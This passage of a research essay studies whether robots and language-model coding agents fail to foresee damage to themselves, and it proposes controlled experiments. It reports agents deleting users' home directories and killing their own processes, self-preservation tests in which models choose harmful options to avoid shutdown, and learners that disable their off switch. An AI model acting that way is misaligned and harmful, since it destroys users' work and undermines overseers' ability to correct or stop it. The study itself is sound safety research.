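The theorem also gives a bound on the error. If the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to $n$ sub-goals is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

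$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a perfect agent and $n = 101$, a probability of 0.5 can be recovered to within about 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent can therefore be highly competent without having learned about rare damage.

The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent self-damage. This assumption can hold if engineers repair the robot. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state, but the parcel robot can't observe the countdown to its fault. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to randomised policies and to agents that observe only part of the state, provided the goals refer to the hidden state. If the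 goals mention only observations, an optimal agent need not model the hidden state.

The theorem also requires an agent to be competent before we can infer that its model is accurate, and a robot that keeps wrecking its controller may not be. Richens and colleagues describe a variant better suited to this case, which assumes only that the agent's choices are nearly optimal by its own model of the world and recovers that model, including its mistakes. The robot would still need training on many different goals, since the method can't recover the model of a robot that has learned only to deliver parcels.

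The method can also miss knowledge that the agent has but does not act on. If a robot's network registers the fault but this information does not affect its choices, the robot would look like one that had never learned about the fault. A probe could help distinguish the two cases.

### What a probe result would show

The experimenter should probe for the scrambled moves themselves, using activations from just before the robot steps on the tile, when the prediction could still affect its choice. (What a language model says about its own runtime is a different kind of evidence, because its answer may not match its activations.)

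The experimenter trains the probe on the right answers, so the probe might learn that a certain tile leads to a fault even if the agent doesn't represent this. Richens and colleagues raise this objection to probing in general, because it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe or both. Training the same probe on the raw observations and on an untrained copy of the network would give two baselines.

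If the probe clearly beats both, the robot's network has probably learned something about the coming fault. That would count against the strongest kind of blind spot, in which the agent cannot represent the damage at all, but it would not show that the prediction affects what the robot does. To test that, the experimenter has to alter the relevant activations and see whether the robot turns away from the tile, or towards it, more often than after random changes of the same size. If it doesn't, the robot may be predicting the fault without using the prediction to choose its actions.

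A negative result is harder to interpret. The probe may be too simple. In one of Immertreu and colleagues' rooms, a three-layer probe read the agent's coordinates correctly 37% of the time, while a single-layer probe reading the same memory was correct 30% of the time. The information could also be in another layer, or outside the network, on the floor of the environment. And an agent can avoid harm without explicitly predicting it. Empirical Sarsa avoids the whisky because its value estimate for drinking is low, but its table doesn't describe how a drunk agent moves.

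The result means more if the robot keeps stepping on the controller tile and the same kind of probe, with as many examples, can predict a jammed conveyor belt from the network's activations. The network would then appear to represent delayed harm in general but not harm to its own controls. Before attributing the result to the network, the experimenter should check that the program recorded the robot's intended moves as well as the executed ones.

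## Evidence from language-model agents

Experimenters can ask a language-model agent, unlike a gridworld robot, what a command would do to it. Researchers and developers have also described several cases in which these agents damaged their own machinery during ordinary work. Judging these cases takes some care because the agent's parts run in different places, so a command can destroy one and leave the others intact.

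### The parts of a language-model agent

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), an essay that contrasts language-model agents with brains, divides these agents into a learned core, an orchestration layer and tools. The core is a language model, whose weights usually sit on a company's servers. The orchestration layer is an ordinary program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which often runs on the user's computer. It assembles the text the model reads, stores the conversation, decides when to stop or retry, and passes the model's commands to the tools. The output of each command goes back into the conversation for the model to read.

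The essay calls the boundary between the model and this local program the "Cartesian cut". The name describes where engineers have put the controls, and an agent built this way may or may not have the blind spot defined in section 1. But because of the cut, the model can learn facts about the local program, such as which of the computer's running processes it is, only if something writes them into the conversation.

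The model's working memory is its context, the limited amount of text it can read at once. When a conversation outgrows the context, the local program has to drop or summarise the older parts. *Quine* (2026), which describes an agent that runs as a standard Unix process, treats running out of context and losing the process as separate ways for an agent to end. Quine can restart itself in place, which clears the conversation but keeps the process number and open files. A conversation can also continue after its process ends. Anthropic's documentation describes how to restart Claude Code and resume the same conversation in a new process.

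Even an agent's weights can change during a task. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic safety measure had switched the agent to a different model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion.

| Event | Model weights | Local program | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ends its own process | Intact | Stops | Survives if saved to disk |
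| The context fills up | Intact | Keeps running | Loses its older parts |
| The agent deletes its login details | Intact, but out of reach | Keeps running | Survives, but can't continue |
| The provider switches models | Replaced | Keeps running | Survives |

Section 1 defines the agent to include its memory and controls, so the local program and the conversation are both part of it. If the agent were only its weights, nothing it did on a user's laptop could harm it. The experimenter also has to decide which losses count as lasting, since a user can often restart the program in seconds. One workable rule is to count self-damage when the local program stops before the task is finished and nothing restarts it automatically.

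### How the ordinary explanations change

An experimenter could check the parcel robot for an exploration failure by counting its visits to the tile. A similar count is much less informative for a language model, because its training text describes many processes and deletions that the agent has never carried out. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that human text contains solutions and corrected errors that would take an agent a lot of exploration to rediscover. A model may therefore have learned that ending the wrong process is harmful without having done so.

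A model may also learn bad habits from that text. People wrote most of it, and a command can't end the person who types it. "End every Python process and start again" is fairly safe advice for a human reader, but not for an agent whose local program runs on Python. A model that copied the advice without allowing for its own position would have something close to a Cartesian blind spot, learned from data rather than built into an algorithm. One could equally call it a gap in the training data, which examples of agents ending themselves might fill. This route to a blind spot is speculative, but for a language model it is more plausible than anything in AIXI's equations.

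Reinforcement learning could supply the missing examples. All copies of a model share the same weights, so if one copy ends its own process during training, the developer can score that run as a failure, and training on that score can make every copy less likely to do the same. But runs also crash because of faulty equipment, and a developer who discards every crashed run will discard the self-inflicted crashes too. The model would then learn only from runs that did not crash, like the robots in section 4 that were trained on logs from machines that had never opened their own covers.

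Credit assignment also changes when an agent ends its own process, because the loss is immediate but the agent receives no report of it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent whose local program returns tool errors to the model as observations, so that the model can recover from a failed action. If an action stops the local program, the model receives no error. If someone later resumes the conversation, the record may end at the command that stopped the program, and the model could mistake this for a lost connection and issue the command again.

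A limited context can hide the cause of a delayed harm. Suppose a model can read 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and each step adds 2,000. If the local program drops the oldest text, each action disappears after 100 steps. An agent that deletes its login details at step 10 and fails to reconnect at step 150 then has no record of the deletion. Restoring the missing text, as with the parcel robot's log in section 5, would test whether the limited context hid the cause.

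Distribution shift is especially hard to rule out because outsiders seldom know which software setups a model encountered in training. The essay on the Cartesian cut notes that superficial changes to prompts or to the format of stored memory can alter an agent's behaviour even when the task is unchanged. It adds that models trained on text can describe fluently what to do but predict poorly what will happen when they act through a particular tool.

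### Agents that ended their own process

The most informative case is in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026). Horstmann, Lin and colleagues asked coding agents to turn videos of fruit flies into a statistical analysis. In two of the 96 trials, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, ended its own session.

In one of these, the agent had started a script called `fly_pipeline.py` in the background and then decided to speed it up. To stop the old version, it ended every process whose command line (the text used to start it) contained "fly_pipeline". But Horstmann and colleagues had started Claude Code with the whole task prompt on its command line, and the prompt named the script, so the agent also ended its own process.

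The command even guarded against a similar mistake. A search of the process list often finds the search program itself, because that program's command line contains the search term, so the agent's command filtered it out. Programmers have used this trick for decades, but they have had little reason to filter out whoever wrote the command, since a human writer doesn't appear in the process list.

Missing information is one plausible cause, since the agent may have had no way of knowing, without checking, that its prompt was on a command line. The unusual setup is another. In an ordinary session, where the user types the prompt after starting the program, the same command probably would not have ended the agent. Haste is also plausible, because the agent did not read the list of matches before passing it to the command that ended them.

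In the same run, the agent also checked on a model-training job it had started and misread 458 minutes of total processor time as elapsed time. It ended the job, which had been running for only 11 minutes, by process number, a method that can't match the agent by accident. The later script's output had also included a process number, so the agent may have had a safer way to stop that script, although using that number alone might have left its helper programs running. A blind spot would also explain the self-termination, but the run can be explained without one.

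*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can carry out AI research, reports one case of an agent shutting itself down in more than 35 trials. Claude Code was trying to clean up duplicate Python processes. Its first command selected usernames instead of process numbers, and its second forcibly ended every Python process on the machine, including the agent itself.

That second command would have ended other users' Python programs too, so it doesn't suggest that the agent was careless only about its own. The idea of cleaning up may have contributed. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) attributed 100 of its cases, about 23%, to requests that stressed a clean or tidy result. The agent in *ResearchGym* seems to have decided to tidy up on its own, but it may have made the same association between tidying and deleting.

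After the researchers resumed the task, the agent checked another program's training log at least six times over eight hours. It found that the file had stopped changing but never inferred that the training had crashed. Poor tracking of processes in general is therefore a strong alternative to any explanation that applies only to the agent's own process.

### Agents that deleted files they needed

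Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a software company's second-hand account, describes how Claude Code wiped a developer's home directory. The deletion command ended with a few extra characters that stood for everything in that directory. The deleted files included the Keychain, where a Mac stores passwords, and without it Claude Code could no longer connect to its own model.

The command damaged the agent itself, but it also destroyed years of the developer's photos and work. An agent that overlooked only its own machinery would still have had good reason to avoid running it. Most likely, the agent misjudged which files the command covered, and lost its login details as a side effect.

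A newer model made a similar mistake. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model had tried to point `HOME`, the variable that stores the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The users had given it full access without a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what a program can damage. An agent's own settings and saved conversations are often stored in the home directory, so this mistake can harm the agent too. But the mistake is about what a name refers to, and an agent could make it with anyone's files. Redefining `HOME` is also unusual, so distribution shift remains a possible cause.

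Agents make similar errors with files unrelated to themselves. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports one case. Junctions are links that make one folder appear inside another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed reports of agents that had overwritten, deleted or leaked files. Among the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%.

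People are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, so these percentages don't show how often agents cause harm. They do suggest that agents often fail to recognise the effects of their commands, whoever owns the files. Showing a blind spot would require evidence that an agent does worse when the thing at risk is part of itself, and none of these cases includes that comparison.

### What self-preservation tests show

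Researchers have also tested language models for self-preservation by placing them in scenarios where they face shutdown or replacement and recording whether they try to prevent it. For *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 such scenarios. Each one gives the model a role, describes a threat to its survival and offers two written options. One is ethical but may lead to shutdown, and the other keeps the model running at other people's expense.

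The prompt described the threat and the likely result of each choice, so a model that picked the harmful option did not have to notice the danger on its own. Horstmann and colleagues' agent had no such description. Its command looked routine and was fatal only because of a detail of how the researchers had launched the agent.

The answers also depend heavily on framing. Lu and colleagues asked each model to make a choice in a "superficial" thought shown to users and another in an "inner" thought that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%. Lu and colleagues regard the inner thought as closer to what guides a model's actions, but asking for a secret thought may also lead a model to role-play a machine that has something to hide.

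Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control. They rated the evidence for self-preservation, which came from two studies, "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the property but has serious gaps. In one study, harmful action was the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the model may have been solving the problem it was given. Models in that study sometimes argued from their value to the organisation and not from any interest of their own. In the other study, the behaviour became much less common when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat.

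Uuk and colleagues concluded that role-playing and instruction-following could still explain both results. Neither study tested whether a model takes precautions over a long period, which would be closer to avoiding an unannounced hazard. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, similarly stresses that researchers told models about an imminent shutdown to provoke rare behaviour. Chin attributes the models' responses to the goals and options in the scenario, not to a will to survive.

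In their review, Uuk and colleagues were more sceptical about situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of what it is and how it works. They rated this property "weakly implausible". A model that states correct facts about itself may have memorised them. More generous scoring could reverse the rating, which covers only models released up to mid-2025.

Self-preservation tests are evidence against the most extreme kind of blind spot, in which an agent can't represent its own end at all, because a model that reads about its coming shutdown can work out that it will not finish its task. It might not reach the same conclusion from a list of processes. A model that resists every shutdown described to it could still run the command that stopped Horstmann and colleagues' agent. A model could also check a process list carefully before ending anything, even if it accepts every shutdown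 described to it.

### Asking first, then watching

A more direct test would compare a model's prediction about a command with its behaviour. The experimenter could save an agent's conversation just before the agent issued a self-destructive command, then make 200 copies of the whole setup in a sandbox. In 100 copies, the experimenter would ask the agent which processes the command would end and what would happen to the task. In the other 100, the agent would continue without being asked anything.

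The two groups have to be separate because the question might alert the agent to the danger. The experimenter should also ask about harmless commands, so that the question alone doesn't reveal the answer. All the agents should see the same process list, because otherwise a wrong answer might mean only that the agent lacked the information.

Suppose 90 of the 100 agents that are asked answer correctly that the command would stop their own local program, but 40 of the 100 that are left alone issue it. If these rates hold for the setup in general, at least $90+40-100=30$ agents in every hundred would answer correctly if asked, but would issue the command if left alone. Those agents can predict the harm but don't use the prediction when they act, like the ignorant agents in section 2. If most of the answers were wrong instead, the problem would be that the agents fail to predict the harm.

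Starting from a saved conversation also reduces the number of runs the test needs. If agents ended themselves in about 2% of full runs, distinguishing that rate from 1% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 2,300 runs in each condition. Agents should make the mistake much more often when they start from conversations that have already reached the dangerous point, although the results then apply only to situations like those.

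No published study appears to have run this comparison on self-damage. The file-damage reports are the nearest evidence, but they record how agents reacted after the harm, not what they would have predicted beforehand. A gap between a model's answers and its actions wouldn't be enough to show a blind spot, because a model that answers questions better than it acts should show a similar gap with programs other than its own.

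### Whose process it is, and whether the agent knows

The experimenter therefore needs a matched external hazard. A good candidate is a second copy of the same local program, running another agent that does an essential part of the same task. Both processes would have the same name and equally misleading command lines, and losing either would ruin the task. A careless search would match the agent's own process in half of the runs and its partner's in the other half.

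If agents end their own process in 30% of runs and their partner's in 28%, they are probably careless with processes in general. Rates of 30% and 5% would suggest a problem specific to their own process. Only the first attempt in each run should count, because an agent can see and learn from the result of ending its partner's process, but not its own.

Even a large difference might only mean that the agent can't tell which process is its own. To check, the experimenter could add a sentence to some conversations saying which process relays the agent's commands. Other conversations would get an equally long sentence identifying the partner's process, and the rest would get neither. The added sentence shouldn't tell the agent to protect anything, because an agent could obey that instruction without understanding the harm. Agents can also look up their own process number, so the experimenter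 should record how many do so before they end a group of processes.

Some evidence suggests that agents can use information about what they run on. In *BOXBOX* (2026), agents could edit the code of their own local program. During a long build, the terminal shell that ran one agent's commands stopped working, and the local program raised an error before its own recovery routine could run. The agent changed the code to call the recovery routine instead. But it made this repair after a failure it hadn't caused, which is easier than foreseeing one.

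If the added sentence stops agents from ending their own process, they were missing a fact that a developer can easily supply. A blind spot becomes a serious candidate explanation if agents spare their partner's process once they know which it is, but still end their own when they have the same information about it. The experimenter could then repeat the ask-then-act comparison with the added sentence in place, to find out whether those agents fail to predict the loss or predict it and issue the command anyway.

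## A combined experiment and how to read its results

Each control described so far rules out one ordinary explanation for the parcel robot's step onto the controller tile. But several causes can act at once, so testing for a Cartesian blind spot requires combining the controls in one experiment. For some kinds of self-damage, part of the result already follows from mathematics.

### Hazards that no learner can tell apart

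Imagine two warehouses, each with a tile that makes half of the robot's later moves random. The tile damages the robot's controller in one warehouse and opens a valve in the other, spreading oil that makes the robot slide. If the observations, recorded actions and rewards follow the same pattern in both warehouses, and neither hazard alters the learning program, any robot that learns to avoid the oil in one will also learn to avoid damaging its controller in the other.

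The definition behind this claim comes from Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*. Two environments $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ with the same actions and observations are equivalent if, for every policy $\pi$ and all histories $h$ and $h'$,

$$\mu(h'\mid h,\pi)=\mu^*(h'\mid h,\pi).$$

A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, where observations include rewards. A policy is any rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent the same way. A learning program fits this definition because its current parameters depend only on its starting parameters, what it has recorded and any random numbers it has drawn.

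Leaving aside the first observation, the probability of a history is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

$$P(h_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\;\mu(o_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k).$$

The environment's factor is the same in both warehouses, and a given robot follows the same policy in both. The robot is therefore equally likely to step on either tile, regardless of how well it understands its own construction.

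Both conditions matter. Q-learning can treat whisky and oil differently, as section 3 explained, because the program records different actions in the two cases. If the damage overwrites the robot's parameters, it also changes the agent's factor, so the argument no longer applies.

A theory can still guarantee different results for two descriptions of the same problem. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* gives an example with two equally common situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The program can't distinguish them and predicts 0.5 for both. One could also describe this as a single situation with a random reward. Only one action is available, so the program receives an average reward of 0.5 under either description. But a standard theorem guarantees an average of 0.5 under the single-situation description and only -0.5 under the two-situation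 description.

### Naming the damaged part

The experimenter has to state which part of the robot the tile damages and what counts as the robot. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency depends on choices such as where to draw its boundary. The experimenter should therefore fix that boundary before training starts. Here the robot includes its controller, camera, memory, network and running program, but not the floor.

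| Damaged channel | Self-damage | External hazard | Can the recorded streams match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | The controller scrambles moves | Oil scrambles moves | Yes, if the program records intended moves for both |
| Observation | The camera goes black | The warehouse lights fail | Yes |
| Memory | The robot loses its notes | A belt jams, at equal cost | No |
| Parameters | The tile overwrites part of the network | A belt jams, at equal cost | No |
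| Process | The program stops | The warehouse closes early | Yes, if an intact backup does the learning |

Robots should be equally likely to learn to avoid the camera tile and the lights tile, so comparing the two is a useful check on the experiment. If robots learn to avoid only one, and the difference is too large to be chance, the experimenter has made a mistake, perhaps by giving one tile a colour that is easier to see.

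Before damaging a robot's memory, the experimenter should find out whether the robot uses it. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes a simple test in which a grass or sand tile indicates which end of a room holds the reward. An agent without internal memory can keep track of this cue through its position in the room. Changing the environment partway through a run showed which agents used internal memory, while watching them did not. A parcel robot that stores information in its position might be little affected when a tile wipes its notes.

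Damage to parameters needs a different remedy from damage to executed actions. Suppose engineers restore the network from a backup after each shift and train it on the shift's log, in which a warning light marks the damage. Q-learning would still value the tile as though the robot will choose well afterwards. A learning target that includes the robot's actual later moves can correct this. Recording intended moves doesn't help, because the damaged network chose the bad moves itself, so the intended and executed moves in the log are the same.

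### The conditions

The main experiment uses the controller tile and the oil tile because their recorded streams can match exactly. The experimenter trains each robot with only one type of tile, in a randomly assigned colour, and crosses tile type with four other factors.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| What the tile harms | The controller, or the floor |
| Exposure | Only the visits the robot makes itself, or 500 forced visits as well |
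| Delay before the harm | None, or 20 steps |
| Test layout | The training layout, or a new one |
| Bonus on the tile | 5 points, or 60 points |

This gives 32 conditions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the fault on the original tile loses the agent about 41 points. To keep that loss the same when the harm is immediate, the tile should scramble about 41% of moves instead of half, assuming earnings fall in proportion to the share of moves scrambled.

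A robot that weighs the loss correctly should avoid the tile when the bonus is 5 points and step on it when the bonus is 60. If it steps on the tile in both cases, it may be ignoring the loss. If it avoids the tile in both cases, it may have learned to avoid tiles of that colour without weighing the loss against the bonus.

The experimenter then repeats the conditions with two changes to the learning setup. One replaces Q-learning with a method that scores the total reward the robot actually earns. The other makes the program record intended moves instead of executed ones. Testing every combination of these changes with the original conditions gives 128 conditions in total.

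For a small board, an evolution strategy is a safer replacement than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, although it needs much more training data. Langlois and Everitt tested both methods and Q-learning on a task that tended to execute whichever actions the policy gave the lowest probability. The evolution strategy earned an average of 0.55, Q-learning earned -0.46, and REINFORCE earned -0.54. REINFORCE probably failed because it credits an executed action as though the policy had selected it.

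The experimenter should also include robots with known defects, such as one with no memory and a Q-learner that records executed moves. If the experiment misidentifies these defects, its results for other robots deserve little trust. Osband and colleagues recommend varying difficulty smoothly instead of using a single pass-or-fail test, so a follow-up could test several delays to find the length at which performance breaks down.

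### Two invented sets of results

Suppose two laboratories each run part of this experiment, with forced exposure, immediate harm and a five-point bonus. The program records the executed moves when the controller is faulty and the robot's commands when the floor is oily. A trained robot fails if its preferred move next to the tile is to step on it.

| Laboratory | Oil, familiar layout | Controller, familiar layout | Oil, new layout | Controller, new layout |
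|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 8% | 30% | 34% |
| B | 5% | 70% | 30% | 75% |

In Laboratory A, moving to a new layout raises the failure rate by about 25 percentage points for both tiles. Changing what the tile damages raises it by only 3 or 4 points, so distribution shift explains most of the failures.

Laboratory B's robots have the same trouble with new layouts, but 70% of them also step on the controller tile in the layout they trained in. Unfamiliar surroundings can't explain that, and the designers have already controlled for lack of experience, delay and a bonus worth taking, so a blind spot is the best explanation.

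In Laboratory B, the difference between the two tiles falls from 65 points in the familiar layout to 45 in the new one, but the blind spot is not necessarily weaker there. With the oil tile, the new layout reduces the success rate from 95% to 70%, or to about 74% of what it was. If it affects the controller tile in the same way, the success rate there should fall from 30% to about 22%. That is a failure rate of 78%, close to the invented figure of 75%.

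Laboratory B should next record intended moves for both tiles. The streams will then match, so any remaining difference between the tiles must be due to chance. If the failure rate for the controller tile falls from 70% to about 5%, the robots had a blind spot caused by how the program kept its records.

### How many robots to train

These percentages are shares of trained robots, so the experimenter has to count training runs instead of episodes. Ten thousand episodes with one robot measure that robot very precisely, but they don't measure another robot that started from different random weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' results differed significantly ($p = 0.0016$).

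Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of cases needed in each group to detect a difference between two proportions, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the two proportions. The usual choices are $z_\alpha = 1.96$, which allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and $z_\beta = 0.84$, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The experimenter needs about 293 robots per condition to distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 30% one. Halving the difference roughly quadruples that number.

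Laboratory B would need only about eight robots per condition to distinguish 5% from 70%, because the rates are so far apart. Laboratory A would need about 1,060 per condition to distinguish 5% from 8%, and about 2,130 to distinguish 30% from 34%. With 30 per condition, the number Martin and colleagues used to compare rewards with and without paths on the floor, an experimenter could reliably distinguish a 20% failure rate only from a rate of about 55% or higher.

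A numerical score, such as the share of visits on which a robot steps on the tile, can require fewer runs than a yes-or-no result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of five points, detecting a five-point improvement takes 16 runs per condition and detecting a two-point improvement takes about 99. But a numerical score saves few runs if every robot either always steps on the tile or never does. Such all-or-nothing results also violate the assumptions of common tests, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) warns that this can make the tests' error rates inaccurate.

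Testing whether a remedy reduces the difference between the tiles takes still more robots, because the experimenter has to compare two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a 10-point reduction when failure rates are around 25% takes roughly 590 robots in each of four conditions.

Running all 128 conditions with 293 robots each would take about 37,500 training runs. A much smaller first pass could leave out the 60-point bonus and the changes to the learning setup, which leaves 16 conditions, eight for each tile. With 37 robots in each condition, the experimenter has 296 per tile and can compare the tiles' average failure rates. The averages could hide a blind spot that appears only under certain conditions, but comparing them would show where to look more closely. Training on small boards is also cheap. In 2019, Osband and colleagues could run their whole suite of tests on a DQN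 agent for less than $6.

If 10% of training runs crash for reasons unrelated to the tile, the formula in Hickey and colleagues' paper for patients who drop out of a trial raises the number of runs needed from 293 to about 326. But crashes that the tile causes count as failures, so the experimenter should keep those runs in the analysis.

The experimenter should also choose the main comparison in advance, because 16 independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Martin and colleagues used one set of runs to choose a learning rate and another to report results. Doing the same here would stop the experimenter from tuning the robots to one tile.

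### What each pattern suggests

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Robots step on both tiles until they have had forced exposure | Exploration failure |
| Robots avoid both when the harm is immediate but step on both when it is late, unless a warning light comes on | Credit-assignment failure |
| Robots step on both only in new layouts, and stop after practice there | Distribution shift |
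| Robots step on either tile only when the bonus exceeds the discounted loss | No failure, because the objective rewards the damage |
| Robots avoid both for a while, then start stepping on both again | Forgetting |
| Robots step on both in every condition | A general training fault, such as a network that is too small |
| Robots step only on the controller tile until the program records intended moves | A recording fault |
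| Robots step only on the tile that harms them until the learning target includes their actual later moves | A fault in the learning objective |
| Robots step only on the tile that harms them until engineers restore the log | Lost evidence |
| Robots step only on the tile that harms them, whatever the experimenter changes | A practical obstacle |
| Robots step only on the external tile | Badly matched tiles or a programming error |

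The whisky agents fit both the recording row and the learning-objective row, while robots with overwritten parameters fit only the learning-objective row. The two changes together can therefore help locate the fault.

### Artifact, setup fault or obstacle

The experimenter should first apply the ordinary remedies, which are enough experience of the harm, adequate memory, a warning light and varied layouts. If the robots then avoid both tiles about equally well, embeddedness is a formal artifact for that kind of robot and damage.

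If the robots still do worse with the controller tile, and changing the objective or the record fixes this, the learning setup is the cause. The whisky result from section 3 fits this intermediate conclusion.

The choice of repair affects more than self-damage. Langlois and Everitt also tested their algorithms in a room where an agent could disable its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy, which avoided the whisky, learned to disable the switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which drank the whisky, did not. Changing the objective may therefore make a robot resist its supervisor as well as protect its controller. Changing which moves are recorded is more selective, because the designer can record the intended move when a fault occurs and the executed move when a supervisor intervenes.

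If the difference survives both changes, embeddedness is a practical obstacle. That outcome is impossible for the camera and the lights, and also for the controller and oil tiles, whose streams become identical when the log records intended moves. A practical obstacle could appear only when the damage reaches the robot's memory, parameters or running program, or when the robot has to avoid a harm it has never experienced. Even then, the experimenter should restore the log before concluding that the obstacle exists.

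### A test with fatal harm

A robot can't learn from its own destruction, so the experiment also needs to test whether the robot can predict fatal harm from milder harms. Wyeth's argument (section 2) that AIXI could learn from harmless tampering to avoid the anvil depends on a similar inference.

Suppose the warehouse has several weak presses and one strong one. A weak press dents the robot and scrambles its moves until engineers repair the damage at the end of the shift. The strong press would destroy the robot. During training, the robot enters weak presses and watches the strong press destroy other robots of the same model. In the test, it can collect five points by entering the strong press. A healthy robot that earns one point per step can expect to earn 100 discounted points at $\gamma = 0.99$, so it should stay out.

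The matched external hazard is a set of fire switches. Weak switches close half of the warehouse until the end of the shift, and a strong one burns the warehouse down. The robot uses weak switches and watches other warehouses burn. It can then earn five points by pressing the strong switch in its own warehouse. It would survive the fire but earn nothing afterwards, so it would lose 100 points from either hazard.

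For each hazard, one group of robots should experience mild damage in training, a second should observe others, a third should do both and a fourth should do neither. The test should also include a harmless machine that the robot has never seen, because a robot that refuses everything unfamiliar would avoid the press without having learned that it is dangerous. Each robot should make one choice with no further training. The experimenter can test several copies of a robot, but they count as one robot because they share one training run.

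If robots refuse to burn down the warehouse but enter the strong press, they may have a blind spot about their own destruction. If they do both, they have a broader problem generalizing from mild losses to permanent ones. A robot that refuses the press after mild damage, but not after watching other robots, may not have worked out that what happened to them could happen to it.

This test doesn't suit a simple Q-learner, which receives no reward or penalty when another robot is crushed. It needs an agent that plans by predicting what will happen, or a language-model agent that can read accident reports. The agent Miles designed comes closest, since it watches a copy of itself take a risk, but it has a special sensor for the copy's reward. Miles also sketches agents that copy the value table of whichever agent has earned the most. The robots in this test should not be able to do that, because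 they could inherit a survivor's caution without understanding the danger.

The two hazards are harder to match when the robot can watch others. Armstrong describes environments that look identical to one agent but not to several agents that share the same world. In his example, each of two actions leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. The actions' outcomes are independent in one version and determined by a single hidden fact in another. An agent that acts only once can't tell the versions apart, but two agents that choose different actions and compare results can. Similarly, another robot's accident is more informative if both robots face the same press than if each press works or fails independently. The experimenter therefore has to make fires in other warehouses as informative about the robot's own switch as other robots' accidents are about its own press.

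### Mixed causes and null results

Testing one remedy at a time can make each cause look less important than it is. Suppose delayed harm makes 60% of robots step on a tile, and a new layout independently makes 60% do so. With both causes present, 84% of robots fail. Removing either cause lowers the failure rate by only 24 points, to 60%, but removing both lowers it to zero. Someone who tried the remedies separately could wrongly conclude that a third cause explained the remaining failures. The crossed design prevents this mistake because some robots receive both remedies.

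Causes can also change during training. Lipton and colleagues' agents learned to avoid disasters but later forgot them, so an experimenter who tests robots only once might test them during a safe period. Testing the same robots at several points in training would reveal such changes.

A result of no significant difference is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, points out that statistical evidence alone can't distinguish these possibilities and recommends reporting a confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data. If 4 of 20 robots step on the oil tile and 6 of 20 step on the controller tile, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from about 17 percentage points lower for the controller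 tile to 37 points higher. Such a result would be compatible with both no blind spot and a serious one.

To conclude that embeddedness is a formal artifact, the experimenter should decide beforehand the largest difference that would count as negligible, then check that the whole interval lies below that limit. Suppose the limit is 10 points and Laboratory A trained 293 robots per condition. In the familiar layout, the interval runs from -1 to 7 points, so any blind spot there is negligible by this standard. In the new layout, it runs from about -4 to 12 points, so a difference above the limit remains possible. To exclude a 10-point difference there, the laboratory would need about 465 robots per condition, assuming the failure rates stayed the same. Dismissing a blind spot can therefore take far more evidence than detecting a large one.

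*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) is a good example of how to report a null result. It tested whether agents that revise themselves are especially likely to repair the failure that prompted the revision, and detected no such tendency in the logs of DGM, a system of self-modifying agents. The paper also includes an analysis plan written in advance for another of its studies, with a digital fingerprint of each version so that readers can detect later changes.

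### The nearest published experiments

No published study appears to have run this crossed design. Langlois and Everitt compared learning rules using the same agent-damaging flask, and Miles tested damage to an agent's choices, memory and available actions, but neither included a matched external hazard. Martin and colleagues used closely matched environments, but to study memory aids rather than damage.

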